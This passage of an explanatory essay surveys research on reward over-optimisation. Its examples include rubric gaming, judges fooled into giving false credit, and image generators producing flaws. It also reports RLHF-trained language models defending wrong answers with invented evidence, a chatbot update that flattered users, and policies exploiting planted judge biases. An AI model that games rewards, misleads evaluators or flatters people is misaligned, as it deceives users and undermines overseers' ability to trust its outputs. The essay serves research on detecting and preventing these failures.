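Keeping the best of 22,000 answers would therefore give a worse result than keeping the best of 10. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement, so values of d are not comparable between the two methods.

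Random error alone would not normally make quality fall. If each score were the true quality plus some ordinary noise, choosing the highest score would partly select for lucky noise. The chosen answers would be worse than their scores implied, but they would still get better as the score rose. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may have learned to reward length itself, and under heavy optimisation it may go on doing so long after extra length has stopped helping.

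Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, but in this experiment the penalty worked no better than stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Developers can also train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also happens with this method, and that the formula used to describe it in reinforcement learning fits well here too.

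More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Their limit is roughly:

largest gain ≈ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much the true quality of answers varies, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Letting K grow much beyond log(pM) adds risk with no possible benefit.

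The rule closely fitted the results when the researchers tested it with labels from a 70-billion-parameter model. A plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models, but the results clearly rule out improvement proportional to the number of comparisons. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used no human voters, so neither study covers mistakes like those made by the people who watched the robot hand.

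### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a different problem, in which a machine's objective includes only some of the qualities a person cares about. All the qualities compete for limited resources.

Suppose a story generator is limited to 1,000 words, and readers care about plot and voice, but the score counts only plot. At first readers benefit, because cutting repetition makes room for more plot without harming the voice. Once the repetition is gone, each new event has to replace a sentence that carried the voice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, if a machine keeps optimising a score that omits things a person cares about, the person's loss has no limit, whichever optimisation method the machine uses.

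The argument applies to rubrics because the articulability gap is what the criteria leave out. A learned score can also leave things out if few votes depended on them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The person can keep updating the objective after seeing results, or the machine can avoid changing anything the objective leaves out. Christiano and colleagues did the first by collecting votes throughout training.

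### Vivid colours and malformed objects

Image generators show both problems. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on several rewards, mostly one at a time. One was HPS, an earlier relative of HPSv3 that had been trained on people's choices between images. Training on it produced striking colours that became unrealistically saturated. Two other rewards checked whether the picture contained the requested objects or matched the prompt, and training on these led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Training on a reward tended to raise that reward's score and similar ones while other measures of quality got worse.

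With every reward tested, the generators produced malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the object detector helped only a little.

To see why the rewards had not prevented this, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had visible flaws. They counted how often each reward gave the flawless picture the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

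| Reward | What it measures | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | Beauty | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | Requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | Match to the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
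| UnifiedReward | Quality and match | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | Visible flaws | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Two of the existing rewards gave the flawed picture the higher score more than half the time. HPS, which was trained on people's choices, did only slightly better than chance. An object detector can recognise a bent racket as a racket, so it usually gave both pictures the same score.

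Hong and colleagues built the last reward in the table as a remedy. They ask a model that can read images whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws, and use the probability of the answer "no" as the score. Software improved the question's wording by testing variations on about 200 labelled pictures. The final version mentions odd lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

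Adding this reward to HPS raised the smaller generator's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58, as judged by GPT-4o. Its beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because the colours became less vivid. ArtifactReward is in effect a single written criterion, and it worked because people can easily name this fault once they have seen it. It still got about one pair in five wrong, so longer training might lead the generator to produce flaws that the reward misses.

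### Convincing wrong answers

Text can mislead people much as the camera angle did. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models to earn human approval on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

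Although the researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. Asking these judges to explain their votes would probably not have helped, since they believed the answers were right.

Rewarding approval can also encourage flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

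Before the release, some expert testers felt that something about the model was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because automatic evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. It had no specific test for sycophancy, so it did not measure the problem that the testers had noticed before anyone could state it precisely. OpenAI later said it would let such concerns block a release even when the metrics looked good.

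### What models exploit in a rubric

A rubric might seem to solve these problems, because it lists what counts and anyone can read it. The judge's verdicts on the criteria usually combine into one reward:

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

A policy can game this reward by fooling the judge or by exploiting what the rubric omits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they took the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many of these credits GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

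With the weak judge, the share of false credit rose during training from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Both judges made similar mistakes. If a criterion requires the name of a drug and its main risk, for example, a judge might give credit for the drug alone, treat the risk as implied, or accept a different risk. Each type of mistake accounted for roughly a third of more than 53,000 cases.

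The stronger judge did not stop the policy from exploiting gaps in the rubric. When the three reference models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training had changed the answers as follows:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
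| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

One possible cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this link is a correlation, and their judges of overall quality were also language models. But a stronger judge roughly halved the decline in medicine and cut it even more in science, so the effects of the two kinds of gaming probably add together.

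A judge may also favor features that the rubric doesn't mention. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted four such biases. Their judge gave a bonus for particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They tried each bias on two sets of tasks, and the policy learned to exploit it in six of the eight cases, starting between training steps 68 and 478.

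Policies found a bias sooner when the favoured feature already often appeared in good answers, because ordinary training reinforced the feature along with those answers. Training with a bias could leave a model worse than before training. On a health benchmark, the original model scored 42.8, compared with 47.4 after normal rubric training and 36.1 after training with the bias for self-praise.

### Do sharper rubrics help?

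Better criteria help, especially if they distinguish excellent answers from good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically why these distinctions matter in *Chasing the Tail*. Training multiplies the probability of an answer by an exponential function of its score, so the policy soon produces mostly high-scoring answers. Errors in ranking the best answers then affect almost everything the policy writes, while errors in ranking poor ones have little effect.

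One method scores a set of answers with the current rubric, takes the top two, has a language model add a criterion that separates them, and repeats. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the model added a requirement to say that the patient needed an urgent scan. Researchers trained policies on the original and refined rubrics and compared each with a stronger model. The refined rubrics raised the win rate from 21.7% to 34.4% in health and from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance.

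Quality peaked early and then fell quickly with the original rubrics. It held up for much longer with the refined ones, but over-optimisation still appeared late in training. Even the refined rubrics correctly ranked fewer than half of the pairs of strong answers, counting ties as errors. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which probably favoured the method.

Another approach is to make the rubric less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first tested training with a fixed rubric. On medical questions, the score from the training judge climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran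 to the maximum length.

The researchers then removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A template that satisfies one vague criterion, such as "well-organized", earns credit only some of the time under this method. For the largest policy, removing about half the criteria raised the average late score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping similar criteria together worked even better, because the same trick could no longer earn credit through a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers made the decline worse.

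Random removal slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In medicine, the best score at any point in training was almost the same with and without it, so stopping at the right moment would have worked nearly as well. Knowing when to stop is hard because the training score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal of when to stop that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric while it wrote an answer, then measured how much less likely that answer would have been without the rubric. When this difference stopped shrinking, real quality had usually stopped improving.

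Developers can also look for faults in rubrics before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs them at that stage, and presents this as an addition to safeguards used during training.

Rubrics therefore show the same rise and fall as learned scores, so written criteria are not safe to optimise without limit either. But they are easier to repair, because a person can find the criterion that a policy exploited and rewrite it.

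### The Arena study: votes and checklists together

Votes capture qualities that people can't put into words, and checklists can protect specific requirements. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) combines the two to train image generators. Most of the team works at Arena, a company that runs a public website where people compare the outputs of anonymous models.

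A reward model was trained on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators, then used to train FLUX.2-dev, an openly available generator with 32 billion parameters. When this was the only reward, the predicted preference kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. At its best, the trained generator won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original, as judged by the language model Gemini-3.5-flash. Its pictures remained attractive but increasingly left out things the prompt had asked for.

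Ban and colleagues attribute this to scoring many qualities with a single number. Suppose dramatic lighting adds 0.5 to the predicted score and leaving out a requested teapot subtracts 0.3. A generator that does both gains 0.2, and it can repeat the trade with every object in the prompt. The reward model learns only a small penalty for missing objects because relatively few votes depend on one, even though voters care about them.

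The researchers added two checklists, and another model answered the questions for each picture:

- **Requested content.** A language model turned each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. If a picture has no mandala, the question of whether the mandala is symmetrical automatically gets a "no".
- **Unwanted additions.** Further questions asked about anything the prompt ruled out, such as a background in a logo that should have none. These counted only when the prompt called for strict compliance. The prompt "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention, so extra details there are welcome.

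Checklists alone would not have been a safe substitute for votes. A generator trained only on the questions about requested content won 36.6% of comparisons with the original, because its pictures lost detail and style. A generator trained on votes and both checklists won 64.2%. Applying the questions about additions to every prompt lowered this to 60.5%.

Ban and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, then added them with equal weights.

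### Vetoes and bonuses

The researchers next examined 205 failed pictures from this generator and noticed two recurring tricks. It added unrequested garbled text, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector for each trick. One checks whether the picture is free of meaningless text. The other compares the picture with one from the original generator to determine which looks more photographic.

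A detector could give a bonus to every picture that passes. But this creates another score to maximise, and a dull picture with no writing in it would earn the bonus too. Ban and colleagues used the detectors as vetoes instead:

adjusted preference = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference reward on the common scale, and v is 1 if a detector finds a trick and 0 if not. An attractive picture with z = 1.5 and garbled text drops to 0. A poor picture with z = −0.5 stays at −0.5, so the trick can't improve its score. A picture without tricks keeps its score and gets no bonus. Against the original, the generator won 63.5% of comparisons with vetoes and 52.6% with bonuses.

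The vetoes alone did not improve the overall result, since the generator without detectors had won 64.2%. But the two generators failed on different prompts. The one with vetoes was better at clean text and following the prompt, while the other was better at composition. Averaging the changes that training had made to their parameters produced a third generator, which won 66.0%. The margins of error overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

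Visitors to Arena then compared the generators with competitors without knowing which was which:

| Version of FLUX.2-dev | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Original | 1132.8 |
| Votes and checklists | 1190.3 |
| Average of the versions with and without vetoes | 1202.1 |

The total gain was 69 points on Arena's Elo scale, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. More than 57 points came before the researchers added detectors, and the remaining 12 are within the margin of error. The study is therefore strong evidence for combining votes with checklists, but weaker evidence that detectors add much.

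A similar method raised the score of another generator, Ideogram-4, by about 20 points, to the highest of any openly available model at the time. Using votes alone had made the generator much worse, and that version won only 26.6% of comparisons with the original.

More votes also helped, though with diminishing returns. FLUX.2-dev won 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had learned from about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with all of them. Aouad and colleagues would predict slow growth like this, but three points are too few to test their formula.

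Ban and colleagues ran each experiment only once and drew their training votes and their final test from the same website. If Arena's visitors tend to overlook certain flaws, a generator could learn to produce those flaws and still score well. The detectors also cover only tricks that somebody has already noticed, because people had to recognise what was wrong and put it into words before they could write a veto.

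### How visible is the gaming?

The signals differ in how training can go wrong and in what it takes to notice. Researchers have tested comparisons and rubrics under heavy optimisation much more than the others, so the remaining rows rest partly on inference:

| Signal | How a model can do well without serving the preference | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | It predicts people's actions from a cue that did not cause them | Letting the model act, since more recordings may contain the same cue |
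| Corrections and direct edits | It makes faults that people miss or don't bother to fix | Careful checks of work that people left alone |
| Comparisons | It looks better than it is, or gives up qualities that decide few votes | Separate measures of each quality, or judges with more time or a better view |
| Sketches | It follows the lines so closely that the picture suffers | Usually a glance by the person who drew them |
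| Latent-space movement | It changes other qualities along with the one the person wanted | Comparison with the starting point, which is easier for a picture than for a long text |
| Written instructions | It satisfies the wording and misses the intention | Usually the reaction of the person who wrote them |
| Rubrics | It pads answers, uses templates or meets only part of a criterion | A stronger judge for false credit, and a judge without the rubric for missing criteria |

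A person who asks for one picture sees the result and can reject it. The danger grows when a developer turns many such reactions into a reward, because training may produce millions of outputs that nobody inspects. Gaming is hardest to notice when the outputs fool the people who supply the signal. In the robot hand example, more votes from the same camera angle would only have made the reward model more confident.
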